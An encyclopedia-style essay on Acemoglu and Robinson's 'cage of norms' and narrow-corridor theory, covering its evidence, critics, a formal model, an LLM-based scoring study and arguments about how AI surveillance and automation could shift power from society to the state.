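# Acemoglu and Robinson's "cage of norms" in debates on AI and liberty

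## What Acemoglu and Robinson mean by the cage of norms

The "cage of norms" is a term for the customs that restrict people's freedom in societies without a state. These customs can stop people from killing and robbing one another, but they also keep people in unequal roles under chiefs, elders, kin and husbands. The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson introduced the term in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), where they ask why so few societies have ever been free. They answer that liberty lasts only where a capable state and an organised society hold each other in check. They open the book with rival forecasts of the future, including a "digital dictatorship" that runs on artificial intelligence. Writers on AI have since used the theory to argue about whether the technology will make states too strong or too weak.

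### Liberty as the absence of dominance

The book's idea of liberty starts with John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, for whom free people act and use their possessions as they see fit, "without asking leave, or depending upon the will of any other man". Acemoglu and Robinson add the idea of dominance, which they take from the contemporary philosopher Philip Pettit. One person dominates another when he can harm her arbitrarily, whether or not he ever does. Pettit's examples are a wife who has no redress if her husband beats her, an employee who dares not complain, and a debtor who depends on the moneylender's good will. They may never suffer the harm, because they watch the other's moods, flatter and comply. Economists would call the violence "off the equilibrium path", meaning that it shapes what everybody does without happening, so a count of assaults would miss most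 of the dominance.

Such power can come from custom as well as force. The husband in Pettit's example may be stronger than his wife, but she has no redress because her neighbours and her own family think him within his rights and would send her back to him. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore define liberty as the absence of dominance, whatever its source. They add that a free person must be able in practice to make choices and carry them out, without fear of violence or of "draconian social sanctions".

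Their definition conflates two complaints about custom. Some customs put one person under another's discretion, like the marriage customs in Pettit's example, and this is dominance in his sense. Other customs bind everybody alike without being anyone's will. If a village forbids all its members to eat a certain food or work on a certain day, it is harder to say who dominates whom. Acemoglu and Robinson count both rigid expectations and unequal relations as part of the cage, but their cases are most convincing where a chief, an elder or a husband has discretion over others.

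### Hobbes's case for the state

The classic argument that people need a state comes from Thomas Hobbes, who wrote *Leviathan* during the English Civil War. Without one, he argued, two people who want the same thing and cannot both have it become enemies. Anyone who plants a field or builds a house has only his own strength to defend it, and must expect others to come in numbers and take it. Everyone therefore goes armed and locks his doors. Hobbes called this condition "Warre", by which he meant a known readiness to fight, even when nobody is fighting. Acemoglu and Robinson read this as an early version of Pettit's point. Nobody farms, trades or builds when someone else may take the proceeds, and life is "solitary, poore, nasty, brutish, and short". Hobbes's solution was a common power strong enough to keep everyone in awe, which he named after Leviathan, the sea monster in the Book of Job.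 He thought the result would be the same whether people created this power by agreement or a conqueror imposed it, and that monarchy, aristocracy and democracy differed only in convenience.

Acemoglu and Robinson agree that killing declined once states monopolised violence, but they think Hobbes was far too trusting about what else a state would do. In Huaidian, a Chinese commune, 12,134 people, one in three inhabitants, died within ten months in 1959 and 1960. The harvest of 5.955 million kilos was not unusually low, but the Communist Party had decided to take 6 million. The deaths were caused by what the book calls a Despotic Leviathan, a capable state over whose power society has no say, and not by Warre, Hobbes's term for the conflict of life without a state.

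They also deny that life without a state must be Warre. Their counterexamples include the Mbuti of the Congo rain forest and the Akan, a farming people of modern Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire. Brodie Cruickshank, a British administrator, reported from Ghana in the 1850s that the roads were as safe for merchandise as the best in Europe, and that Manchester cottons and Chinese silks hung in every village.

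### How protection becomes a cage

Later in the century, the French trader Joseph-Marie Bonnat described how Akan villagers settled disputes. Early in the day, the elders and anyone else not working gathered under the shadiest tree, with slaves carrying their masters' chairs. The crowd listened to the quarrel and took sides. The guilty party usually paid in palm wine, which those present shared, but serious cases required a sheep and some gold dust. Norms kept order, as police and statutes do elsewhere. Acemoglu and Robinson use "norms" to mean customs, traditions, rituals and shared expectations about acceptable behaviour. Norms determine who is in the wrong, and a person who defies them risks losing everyone's support. They also allow a community to gather force against outsiders and its own serious offenders.

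A proverb recorded by Robert Rattray shows how much that support was worth. Rattray was a British captain who in 1924 became the first head of the colonial Anthropological Department of Asante, the homeland of one of the largest Akan groups. The proverb runs, "When a chicken separates itself from the rest, a hawk will get it." A person alone was in danger, often from slavers, so people attached themselves to a lineage or a chief with the numbers to protect them, and owed obedience in return. Rattray called this "voluntary servitude" and observed that a man or woman without a master ran the greatest risk of a much harsher bondage.

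A frightened person might sensibly make this exchange. Over generations it became custom. People were born into their obligations, and beliefs about what was proper came to support them. According to the book, nobody designs such norms, but they spread more easily if they are useful to at least some people, and these norms reduced people's exposure to Warre. The explanation begins with danger rather than with any people's peculiar character. In MIT News' *The permanent struggle for liberty*, an article on the book's publication, Acemoglu insisted that its argument as a whole is "not a culturally deterministic one".

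Once customs are entrenched, they spread to matters that have little to do with safety, and influential people interpret them. Acemoglu and Robinson see no reason why chiefs and elders would not tilt the rules in their own favour. In his Nobel lecture, *Paths to the Periphery*, Robinson (2025) describes something like this still happening in rural Ghana, citing research by the economists Markus Goldstein and Christopher Udry. Farmers there get access to land through their family, matrilineage or village. The soil needs fallow years, but if a farmer rests a field, chiefs or other powerful people may give it to someone else. Farmers therefore keep planting without anyone having to threaten them, and output suffers badly. Yet the same system insures people against misfortune and, as Udry told Robinson, leaves nobody in rural Ghana landless.

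A range of conditions lay between freedom and slavery. Families sent children as wards to a more powerful household, which protected them but often kept them permanently. A debtor could hand over a relative as a pawn, to be redeemed when he paid. The book's most telling case is Bwanikwa, a Luba woman from what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, far from Akan country. Her father had a dozen wives. When the head wife, a chief's daughter, died, Luba custom required him to pay three slaves as compensation. He could find only two, so he gave Bwanikwa, one of his four daughters, as the third. He asked her new master to be kind and not to sell her, and promised to redeem her, but never managed to. She was enslaved without a raid, because custom created the debt and made a daughter acceptable payment, and even a man of some standing could not refuse.

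The story of Goi, another Luba, shows why people put up with it. Raiders seized him as a boy in the late nineteenth century, and traders marched him towards the coast until he was so thin that nobody would give a hen for him. A missionary bought him for a coloured handkerchief and told him he was free. Goi did not want to be free, because he thought someone would just catch him and sell him again.

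The book's other main case is the Pashtuns, about 50 million people in Afghanistan and Pakistan, and their customary code, the Pashtunwali. The code prizes hospitality and generosity, but it also requires a man to avenge insult and bloodshed whatever the consequences, so everyone lives with the constant risk of a feud. It restricts women most. On Acemoglu and Robinson's description, they answer to fathers, brothers and husbands, do not work, stay mostly indoors, and go out only under a burka and with a male relative; the punishments for sex outside marriage are savage. If this description is accurate, it meets the book's definition of dominance. But Acemoglu and Robinson rely on a written compilation of the code, cite no figures or testimony from Pashtun women, and write as if all 50 million Pashtuns followed the code to the letter.

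### How violent were stateless societies?

The theory depends on the threat of violence in stateless societies being real. Acemoglu and Robinson cite the anthropologist Carol Ember, who found in 1978 that two-thirds of the hunter-gatherer societies she studied went to war at least every other year and only a tenth had no war. Their main figure comes from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who built on work by Lawrence Keeley. Pinker compiled evidence on 27 stateless societies that anthropologists had studied over the past two centuries, and estimated more than 500 violent deaths a year per 100,000 people.

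Acemoglu and Robinson turn this into a risk of about 25% over fifty years, apparently by multiplying 0.5% by fifty. Because a person can die only once, the correct method is to multiply the yearly chances of survival. That gives 0.995⁵⁰, or about 0.78, so the risk is about 22%. The difference is small and may not be an error, because the estimate was "over" 500 and a yearly rate of about 575 would give 25%. They are less precise about the Gebusi of New Guinea, whose murder rate of almost 700 per 100,000 they describe as nearly one person in a hundred each year, when it is closer to one in 145.

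Their comparison is a bigger worry than the arithmetic. They compare Pinker's 500 with homicide rates of 5 per 100,000 in the United States and 0.5 in Norway. His figure includes war deaths, which they acknowledge made up much of the killing, but homicide rates do not. People who live under states also die in wars and at the hands of their own governments, as Acemoglu and Robinson show in their pages on Nazi Germany and Maoist China. Counting those deaths would narrow the gap, though it might not close it. The 27 societies are also not a random sample, because they are ones that happened to attract an anthropologist, and the two centuries in question were a time of colonial expansion, which probably unsettled many of them.

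The Gebusi raise a separate difficulty, because their norms seem to have caused violence. Most of their killings took place in peacetime, seemingly because they believed that witchcraft causes every death and so hunted for a culprit after each one. The Pashtun duty of revenge also produces violence. Warre and the cage can therefore occur together, in the same village and for the same reason, which the theory tends to obscure by presenting custom as the cure for Warre.

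Robinson has since published evidence against this for Africa, the source of most of the book's detailed cases of the cage. In *Africa as a Success Story*, Henn and Robinson (2025) plot recorded conflicts from 1400 to 1800, excluding those between Africans and Europeans, and find far fewer in sub-Saharan Africa than in Europe or Asia until the end of the eighteenth century. They argue that African polities mostly coexisted and that victors seldom took territory. They admit that the records are worst for societies without writing. That alone could explain a good part of the difference.

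Robinson, Jacob Moscona and Nathan Nunn compared 74 African societies that organise politics around branching lineages, such as the Somali and the Nuer, with 71 that do not. Between 1997 and 2014 the lineage societies had about 50% more conflicts, and the conflicts were larger and lasted longer, seemingly because kinship lets people mobilise fighters fast. The result supports Acemoglu and Robinson's suspicion that strong kin groups and peace do not naturally go together. It is weaker evidence about statelessness, since the data come from modern countries with governments, and some lineage societies had states of their own.

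### The Akan case under pressure

The Akan are an awkward example of a stateless people because the Asante, an Akan people, built one of the most powerful states in precolonial Africa. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge this, but reply that the state was built on social foundations from an earlier, stateless time. That may be true, but Rattray collected the proverbs in the twentieth century, after the Asante had lived under their own kings and then under the British, and the proverbs don't show when they originated. "If you have not a master, a beast will catch you" would make as much sense in a slave-trading kingdom as in a stateless society.

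Much of the danger also came from outside. Acemoglu and Robinson concede that a lot of the Warre in Africa grew out of the capture of people for sale. Their account of how pawning worked comes from F. B. Spilsbury, who visited Sierra Leone in 1805 and 1806. In it, a king who could not pay a trading post or slave ship for goods left his wife, sister or child with the traders. An African custom was thus securing credit in the slave trade. That weakens any inference from the cage to what people do when left to themselves, though statelessness may still have contributed. According to UChicago News' *In pre-colonial Africa, political decentralization was by design*, Henn and Robinson hold that extreme fragmentation made it hard to coordinate against outside shocks and helped set polities against one another during the Atlantic trade.

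Among the witnesses, Cruickshank was an administrator, Bonnat a trader, and Rattray a colonial government official. Dugald Campbell, who recorded the stories of Goi and Bwanikwa, was a missionary, and a missionary had some interest in making what he rescued people from seem horrific. The witnesses were not all biased in the same direction, though, since Cruickshank and Bonnat were admiring.

The deepest challenge comes from ethnographers who found freedom in these societies where Acemoglu and Robinson see a cage, and Robinson has done as much as anyone to bring their work to economists' attention. In a revised count, Henn and Robinson estimate that Africa had about 45,000 independent polities in 1880, of which at most 2% were states, and they argue that people kept them small on purpose. The anthropologist Paul Bohannan reported that the Tiv of Nigeria brought down neighbours who had grown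 too powerful by accusing them of witchcraft. The Maasai passed power from one age group to the next. The Igbo say that they have no king, and their villages still decide by consensus in councils where any adult may speak. In his lecture Robinson calls such arrangements "normative orders", asks Western scholars to study them on their own terms, and says he thinks rich democracies could learn from the Igbo. His tone is warmer there than in the book he co-wrote five years earlier.

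Most of this evidence, however, is about the freedom of communities from kings, whereas the cage is about a person's freedom inside the community. A village can guard its independence while its wives, wards and pawns do as their elders tell them. The philosophy that Henn and Robinson quote in explanation holds that the good of all determines the good of each, which is little help to someone who wants to leave. The Tiv kept chiefs from emerging by leaving every prominent man at the mercy of his neighbours' suspicions, which is close to Pettit's definition of dominance. Igbo consensus is the stronger counterexample, because it gives individuals a voice. In *Somewhere in the Middle You Can Survive*, a review of the book, Dixit (2021) argues that "state" and "society" both need to be broken down into their parts. The cage is a good place to start, because elders and pawns both belong to "society"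 but want different things from it.

Other defences of the book concern prosperity more than liberty. Osafo-Kwaako and Robinson (2013), in *Political Centralization in Pre-Colonial Africa*, found that more centralised African societies had better public goods and development, but people who are well provided for may still be under someone else's control.

Claudia Williamson Kramer, reviewing the book for the libertarian Independent Institute, thinks the fear of the cage is "not sufficiently established". She argues that Acemoglu and Robinson never consider a stateless society that is both peaceful and unstifling, although they themselves trace European liberty partly to the assemblies and egalitarian norms of stateless Germanic tribes. Her objection has force against any claim that the cage is inevitable, but it doesn't address what happened to Bwanikwa. The reviewer for the Cato Institute,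 which is also libertarian, grants that the cage is among the most serious arguments against anarchy, but disputes the idea that states free people from it. The reviewer argues that rulers often benefit from enforcing the customs they inherit, as in Saudi Arabia or under the Taliban, and tend to attack custom only when it threatens their own power.

The anthropologist Ernest Gellner made a similar point years earlier. Macfarlane (2000), in *Ernest Gellner and the Conditions of the Exit*, quotes him as saying that the general law of agrarian society is that man must be subject to "either kings or cousins", and quite often to both. Being subject to cousins closely resembles living in the cage of norms, though this comparison is an inference that Macfarlane does not draw.

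## How the balance of state and society affects liberty

Gellner thought that people in agrarian societies had to submit to either kings or cousins. Acemoglu and Robinson believe that a few societies have escaped both, and they use a diagram to explain how. The horizontal axis shows the power of society, meaning people's ability to act together and restrain would-be rulers through norms, associations or elections. The vertical axis shows the power of the state and of the elites who run it. A country's history is a path across the diagram, and liberty develops only in a narrow diagonal corridor up the middle, where the two powers are roughly equal.

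The Despotic Leviathan, such as China, lies above the corridor. The Absent Leviathan lies below it, where the state is missing or too weak to enforce laws and the cage is tightest. The Shackled Leviathan, such as the United States or Britain, lies inside the corridor. It has state capacity, the ability to achieve its objectives, but voters, courts and protesters can hold it to account. Later in the book, Acemoglu and Robinson add the Paper Leviathan, a state that behaves despotically without much capacity. Its rulers seldom try to build capacity because they fear this would mobilise people against them. The diagram does not mark this type, but it would belong near the bottom left corner because state and society are both weak. The corridor does not reach that corner, because state and society both need some basic institutions before they can balance each other.

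Countries stay in the corridor through the Red Queen effect. As a state takes on more tasks, people need stronger means of controlling it, and if they trust those means they will let it do more. The name comes from *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which the Red Queen tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can to stay where she is. James Madison and his allies wanted a federal government that could tax and keep an army, but several American states refused to ratify the Constitution without explicit protection for individual rights, so Madison had to accept a Bill of Rights. The contest can also push a country out of the corridor, as it did in Weimar Germany, where each side tried to destroy the other.

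### How the cage can stop a state from forming

The Tiv accused powerful neighbours of witchcraft because they believed that power over others came from *tsav*, a substance that grows on the heart. Some people had it naturally, but eating human flesh made it grow. The word for people who had it, *mbatsav*, meant both "powerful people" and "witches", so anyone who gained influence was suspected of cannibalism.

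After 1914 the colonial administrator Frederick Lugard wanted to govern the Tiv through their chiefs. They had none with much authority, so he appointed some. In 1939 a cult called Nyambua gave its initiates fly whisks for smelling out *tsav*. The initiates pointed the whisks at the appointed chiefs, who lost their authority. A Tiv elder named Akiga told a British official that such movements went back to the days of the ancestors.

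The Tiv could in principle have built a state and then controlled it, as the Americans did, but Acemoglu and Robinson think the Tiv's methods worked only before a ruler had established himself. An accusation of witchcraft could bring down one ambitious man, but once a ruler had won respect, people would stop believing that all power came from witchcraft. The Tiv also lived in extended families under male elders, with little chance to form associations that could keep watch on a government. One clan would probably have captured any state and crushed the rest, a danger Acemoglu and Robinson call a slippery slope. On this account, the cage helped to perpetuate itself, because the elders' hold over their kin kept people from organising in ways that would have made a state safe.

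Nobody can check this, because the Tiv never let a state get that far. Also, in the best-documented episode, they revolted against chiefs whom a foreign power had imposed, and people with no general distrust of hierarchy might have done the same.

The same fear can paralyse a country that has a parliament. Lebanon has held no census since 1932. A census makes a population what the political scientist James Scott calls "legible", meaning that officials can see who lives where and can then serve, tax or coerce people. Lebanon's Christian, Sunni, Shia and Druze communities divided the offices of state according to the 1932 count, and none of them wants to give better information to a state that a rival might capture. Parliament met 21 times between the election of June 2009 and 2014. When rubbish piled up in Beirut in 2015, protesters formed a movement called YouStink, and soon faced accusations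 of working for one faction or another.

### Caste in India and kinship in Athens

YouStink struggled because Lebanese people suspected one another too much to act together. Acemoglu and Robinson give a similar explanation for India, which has a long history of popular participation but where, they argue, liberty has done no better than in China. They blame caste, the hereditary ranking of groups. Caste restricts people directly, and it also fragments society so badly that people cannot jointly monitor the government or demand much from it. India's state therefore lacks capacity but is still unaccountable.

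Athens took the opposite course. By the early sixth century BCE, many poor Athenians had pledged their own bodies as security for loans, fallen into servitude and lost their rights as citizens. Solon, who became chief magistrate in 594 BCE, cancelled these contracts and banned such loans. He also removed the markers that recorded tenants' duty to hand over a sixth of their produce, which in effect gave the tenants the land. More Athenians could now take part in the assembly. Solon's law against hubris, meaning behaviour intended to humiliate or intimidate, protected even slaves.

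Solon had drawn his council equally from the four traditional tribes. A popular uprising brought Cleisthenes to power in 508 BCE, and he abolished those tribes. He created a council of 500, chosen by lot from ten new tribes based on local districts. According to Aristotle, he wanted Athenians to address one another by district instead of by father's name. The state grew at the same time. It introduced new taxes, and within a few decades about 700 men worked for it in Athens and the surrounding region.

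Cleisthenes also turned an old suspicion of powerful men into a law. Each year the assembly could vote on whether to ostracise someone. If at least 6,000 people voted and half of them agreed, every citizen wrote a name on a piece of pottery, and the man whose name appeared most often had to leave for ten years. Athenians expelled only fifteen people in 180 years. One was Themistocles, who had beaten the Persian fleet at Salamis. He seemed to be getting too powerful, and he wanted to treat Sparta as the real enemy.

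Ostracism resembles a Tiv witchcraft accusation, because both punish a man for what he might become. But Athenians knew when the vote could happen, how many votes it took and how long the exile lasted, and the government kept functioning throughout. The reforms helped some people far more than others. Only male citizens could sit in the assembly, and slaves did much of the democracy's administrative work.

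### The contest as a mathematical model

Acemoglu and Robinson (2023), in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, turn the diagram into a game between two players, the elite that controls the state and civil society. The state's capacity is *s* and society's is *x*, and both lie between 0 and 1. Each player pays to invest in capacity, which wears away at a constant rate δ. They then fight over the country's income, which in the basic model is fixed at 1. The elite wins if

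s ≥ x + σ

where σ is luck, a random number that favours neither side and is more likely to be small than large. If H is the cumulative distribution of σ, the elite wins with probability H(s − x) and society with probability H(x − s).

A small increase in either player's capacity raises its chance of winning at a rate of h(x − s), where h is the probability density of σ. When the players are evenly matched, h is large because a small increase may decide the fight. When one is far ahead, a small increase probably won't change the outcome, so neither player gains much by investing.

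The other ingredient is cost. Investing an amount *i* costs c(i), but a player whose capacity is below a threshold γ pays extra, because the first steps are the hardest. A tax office, for example, needs trained staff throughout the country before it can collect much. Each player invests until the marginal cost equals the marginal benefit, which gives the speed at which each capacity changes:

ẋ = max{(c′ₓ)⁻¹(h(x − s) − max{γₓ − x, 0}), 0} − δ

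ṡ = max{(c′ₛ)⁻¹(h(s − x) − max{γₛ − s, 0}), 0} − δ

The inner bracket is the benefit of investing minus the penalty for being below the threshold. The inverse of the marginal cost, (c′)⁻¹, converts this into an amount of investment, and δ is depreciation.

The simulation in the paper uses a bell-shaped distribution of luck between −1 and 1, thresholds of 0.35, wear of 0.1 and a cost of 3.25i². Suppose the prize is 1. If both players start at 0.5, h is 1, each invests about 0.15, and both grow until they reach the ceiling of 1. If the state starts at 0.8 and society at 0.2, h is only about 0.35, so the state invests 0.05 and society 0.03. Both shrink, but society shrinks faster and ends at zero. The state settles at about 0.40, where it is just worth replacing what wears away. If society has the head start, the result is reversed.

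The model has three stable long-run outcomes. In an inclusive state, the paper's term for the Shackled Leviathan, the state and society both have a capacity of 1. In a despotic state, society's capacity is zero and the state's is between its threshold and 1. In a weak state, the state's capacity is zero and society's is between its threshold and 1. In this basic version, a state and society that start out equally weak can reach the inclusive outcome, whereas the book's corridor leaves out the corner where both are weak. In an appendix, Acemoglu and Robinson add a version in which the inclusive outcome becomes possible only after both capacities have passed certain thresholds.

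The despotic state ends up with less capacity than the inclusive one because an elite without a serious rival has little to gain from building more. In the book, Acemoglu and Robinson support this with evidence from China. Officials told a mother in Beijing to deposit $4,800 to enrol her daughter in a school that was supposed to be free, although the government had banned such fees five times since 2005. In 2007 Li Keqiang, who later became premier, called the country's GDP figures "man-made and unreliable". These cases suggest that the Chinese state is weak at tasks that need honest information from officials and citizens. They are poor evidence that it has less capacity overall, since it also built a huge high-speed rail network, and a single number for capacity cannot capture both facts.

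The model also implies that war can have opposite effects in different countries. If war forces a weak state to build up its capacity, the state may become as powerful as society, and competition between them may then strengthen both. Where state and society are already balanced, the same pressure may lead to despotism and leave the state weaker in the long run. Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate the first case with Switzerland and the second with Prussia, while Montenegro's clans were so strong that the pressure changed little. By the same reasoning, the effect of anything else that strengthens states, including AI, would depend on a country's initial balance of state and society. But these three countries were picked because they turned out differently, so they can only illustrate the model. Testing it would require measuring the power of state and society in many more countries.

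### Twelve countries scored by language models

The book contains no such measurements. Songhori (2026), in *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, used four models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba to produce them for twelve countries, decade by decade. For each decade, each model listed the main events and trends, then scored state and society from 0 to 10 against a written rubric, with its scores for earlier decades in view. This cost about $15. Most of the paths are what a reader of the book would expect. Britain stays in the corridor, China leaves it after 1949 and Iran after 1979, and Chile leaves with the 1973 coup and later returns.

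Songhori compared one model's scores with V-Dem, a large project in which experts rate countries' political institutions. The rank correlation for society's power was 0.89 for China but −0.10 for the United States, where V-Dem's index barely changes, leaving little variation to correlate. Songhori calls this the one low value, although Lebanon's was −0.20. Changes in state power from one decade to the next matched poorly, partly because V-Dem's measure records control of territory, which is high and nearly constant in any settled state. Songhori describes these correlations as about zero for most countries. Seven of the twelve lie between −0.25 and 0.25, but the full set ranges from −0.33 for Lebanon to 0.79 for Somalia, which had only six periods to compare.

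Even close agreement would prove little, because the models had probably seen V-Dem's data in training, as Songhori acknowledges. The models could also have repeated judgments from *The Narrow Corridor* without measuring anything. The scoring prompt names the book, and in the sample exchange Songhori prints, the model's response mentions that Acemoglu and Robinson treat Britain in the 1830s as a case of balanced growth.

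Zambia was the one acknowledged miss. Songhori had guessed that it would be a Paper Leviathan, but the models put it inside the corridor by 2020, with about 5.8 for society and 6.0 for the state, because of its multiparty democracy and peaceful transfers of power since 1991. The models may well be right. However, Colombia scored about 6.4 for society and 5.7 for the state, less than a point from Zambia on each axis, and Songhori counts it as a Paper Leviathan that landed roughly where it should. Songhori drew the edges of the corridor only for illustration, so the method can't settle which of the two countries is inside.

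### Do the axes measure the cage?

India scored about 8.0 for society and 8.5 for the state, which puts it high in the corridor. Songhori writes that this matches the book, but Acemoglu and Robinson describe India as having a powerless society and a state without capacity, which would put it low on both axes. The models' assessments of changes in state power also agreed least for India, with a score of 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

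The high scores have some basis, since India has competitive elections and a long record of mass protest. The rubric measures how well civil society can organise and hold the state to account, including through norms. It has no criterion for whether people can marry outside their caste or whether a wife can leave her husband.

This problem starts with the book's axes. Acemoglu and Robinson count the Tiv's norms against hierarchy as part of society's power. *Non Modernization* repeats that strong norms constrain political hierarchy under an Absent Leviathan. Witchcraft beliefs therefore move the Tiv to the right on the diagram, while caste moves India to the left, although both are cages. A country's position shows how well its people can resist rulers, but shows little about what they do to one another. Acemoglu and Robinson admit that ignoring conflicts within society is "a huge simplification".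 Dixit objected to the same simplification when he asked for "society" to be broken down into its parts.

Being in the corridor does not guarantee liberty either. In 1930, 44 of the 89 counties along Route 66 had "sundown towns", which black people had to leave by nightfall. Acemoglu and Robinson place the United States in the corridor throughout this period. They reply that liberty grows slowly there, and that a country keeps the compromises it made when entering, such as the deal that kept the Bill of Rights from applying to state laws. That is a fair answer, but it means that a country's position on the diagram does not measure its people's liberty. Measuring the cage of norms would require a third axis for how much arbitrary power husbands, elders, employers and neighbours have over a person.

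### Lemieux's objections

Pierre Lemieux, who reviewed the book for the Cato Institute, doubts that states free people from the cage. Acemoglu and Robinson agree about despots, and their chapter on the Middle East explains why a ruler may find it useful to strengthen the cage or even redesign it. But they argue that shackled states can free people from it. A state can loosen a custom for its own reasons. Wyoming, for example, gave women the vote in 1869, before anywhere else in the world, partly to attract female settlers and partly to have enough voters to qualify for statehood.

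Lemieux can reply that his argument also covers democracies. If most people believe in a custom, the government they elect will probably enforce it, or at least leave it alone. After Reconstruction, local police in the American South took part in murdering and terrorising black citizens, and the federal government did little to weaken the norms behind this violence. The balance began to shift only with the civil rights movement of the 1950s. This partly supports Acemoglu and Robinson's view that people have to take liberty for themselves, but it also shows that a capable, elected state can leave a cage of norms in place for generations.

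Lemieux also asks whether order without a state requires a cage of norms. He cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's "abstract order", in which people follow impersonal rules that are the same for everyone, and suggests that a stateless society based on such conventions might have its own narrow corridor. If so, nobody would need to depend on an elder's good will. Acemoglu and Robinson could answer that influential people would bend these rules in their own favor, as they do with custom. Lemieux gives no example of such a society. He says the abstract order developed in modern societies since the Enlightenment, and those societies had states.

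Lemieux's criticism of the book's history is more convincing. Acemoglu and Robinson think Europe needed both Roman bureaucracy and the Germanic assemblies to enter the corridor. Lemieux prefers the historian Walter Scheidel's view that Europe owes its liberty and prosperity to the anarchy that followed Rome's fall.

His last objection is that state and society cannot both grow forever. If they did, the state would eventually have total power over people who had total power to resist it, which is a contradiction. The formal model avoids this by capping both capacities at 1. The two powers are also different abilities, and a country can have both an efficient tax office and a parliament that holds it accountable. But the cap is a mathematical convenience, and it does not show where the limit lies or how free a person would be on reaching it.

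Lemieux borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which a master lets his 100 slaves decide everything about their lives by majority vote. Each of them controls one per cent of his own life and one per cent of everybody else's. None of them is free by Acemoglu and Robinson's definition, because each lives at the mercy of the other 99, but they would count as a powerful society on the diagram.

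## How AI could make the state stronger than society

Acemoglu and Robinson mention AI on the first page of *The Narrow Corridor*, where they set out three forecasts of how history might end. In 1989 the political scientist Francis Fukuyama expected every country to converge on the institutions of the United States. Five years later the journalist Robert Kaplan predicted spreading anarchy. In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in "Why Technology Favors Tyranny" that advances in AI were leading to "digital dictatorships", in which governments could monitor, control and even dictate how people interact, communicate and think.

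Acemoglu and Robinson point to the Chinese state's growing control over the internet, the media and daily life as a reason to take Harari seriously. But they think all three conditions are possible and expect countries to go on differing, rather than the whole world ending up in one of them. They note that the American state already knows a great deal about its citizens and for the most part does not use this knowledge to repress them, because people would complain, demonstrate and vote politicians out. On this view, surveillance technology does not create a despot by itself, but there is a danger that AI might increase the state's power faster than people's ability to check it, or might reduce that ability.

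### Surveillance, enforcement and automated agencies

The fullest application of the corridor to AI is *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, by Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025). By AGI they mean a system that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They think AGI could push a free country out of the corridor, towards either a state that is too weak or a Despotic Leviathan.

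Their paper never uses the phrase "cage of norms". They describe a balance between state capacity and individual liberty, whereas in Acemoglu and Robinson's book the balance is between state and society, and liberty is the result. Their version leaves little room for the relatives, elders and neighbours who can also deny a person liberty. They write much more about how governments could use AI against citizens than about how a husband could use it against his wife.

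The first route to despotism that Bullock and colleagues describe is greater legibility. AGI could analyse huge streams of data as they arrive, letting officials track and predict what individuals do. Electronic payments have already had a similar effect on a smaller scale in India, where they made transactions visible and helped suppress black markets. But people could also use AI to hide, for instance behind complex financial structures or synthetic identities, and billions of AI agents acting for their users might produce more activity than anyone could follow. Bullock and colleagues call this a "legibility arms race" and do not predict a winner. Governments have one advantage, which is that they can ban the tools people use to hide.

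Despotic states may have the most to gain from AI. Acemoglu and Robinson count illegal school fees and unreliable GDP figures as weaknesses of China's state, and both were failures of information. If AI let rulers check on their officials without asking them, despotic states would have one less weakness. This is an inference from the book, and it holds only if the data do not come from the same officials.

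The second way AI could strengthen the state is by making monitoring cheaper. Police usually look through camera footage after somebody has reported a crime, but an AI model could monitor every feed constantly. Bullock and colleagues fear this would lead to "perfect enforcement", in which the authorities consistently punish minor offences they used to overlook. In their example, the American road-safety regulator had Tesla recall a version of its "Full Self-Driving" software in 2022 because the cars rolled slowly through stop signs. Human drivers do this all the time at empty junctions, and the police have discretion to ignore it. Bullock and colleagues write that holding people to the same standard would seem draconian.

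The recall was more thorough than monitoring. The regulator dealt with one company, and a software change removed the option of breaking the rule, so nobody had to watch the cars or fine their owners.

Perfect enforcement is not obviously dominance in Pettit's sense. An officer who can stop one driver and wave the next one through has arbitrary power over both, and a camera that fines every offender removes that power. But legislators wrote many laws expecting the police to be lenient. Bullock and colleagues worry that strict enforcement would freeze such laws in place, though they hope it would expose the bad ones and force legislators to fix them. Their hope is more plausible where voters can make legislators act. Even there, people have often changed laws by breaking them. The suffragettes, whom Acemoglu and Robinson credit with winning British women the vote, refused to pay their taxes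 and chained themselves to the railings outside Parliament. A state that could prevent every offence could prevent such campaigns too.

The third route is the automation of government agencies themselves. Scholars of public administration use the term "system-level bureaucracy" for an agency in which software makes the decisions and few or no officials deal with individual cases. Until now this has suited only routine tasks, but AGI could extend it to work that requires judgment. Bullock and colleagues see benefits in this. The American tax authority, for example, audits many low-income families who claim a particular tax credit, and Black single mothers bear much of the burden. This happens partly because its software can handle only simple returns. A more capable system could audit the complicated returns of the rich.

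An agency run by AI systems instead of officials has nobody to object, delay or leak. If the systems follow instructions, and nobody deliberately gives others a say, very few people will control the decisions. Bullock and colleagues consider this incompatible with the institutions of a free society. They add that nobody can punish an AI system as they would an official, and that a single model serving many agencies could repeat a harmful decision in all of them.

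### When a state no longer needs its people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a change that could weaken society even if no government intended it. States have needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which has given people influence, even those without a vote. A government that wanted a skilled workforce and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian ruler needs people to staff the security services. He can't antagonise them too much, or do too much harm to the part of the population they come from, and any of them may refuse an order.

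AI could do the work, generate the tax revenue and guard the regime. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to "rentier states", which get their revenue from oil or similar sources. A rentier state does not depend on taxing its people, so it can ignore most of them while it buys the loyalty of elites and the army.

Kulveit and colleagues do not cite Acemoglu or Robinson, so the connection to the corridor is an inference, though a fairly direct one, since part of society's power is what people can withhold. Wyoming, for example, gave women the vote partly because it needed settlers. Bullock and colleagues make a similar point, citing Van Noort's argument that factory employment made mass protest both more likely and harder to suppress.

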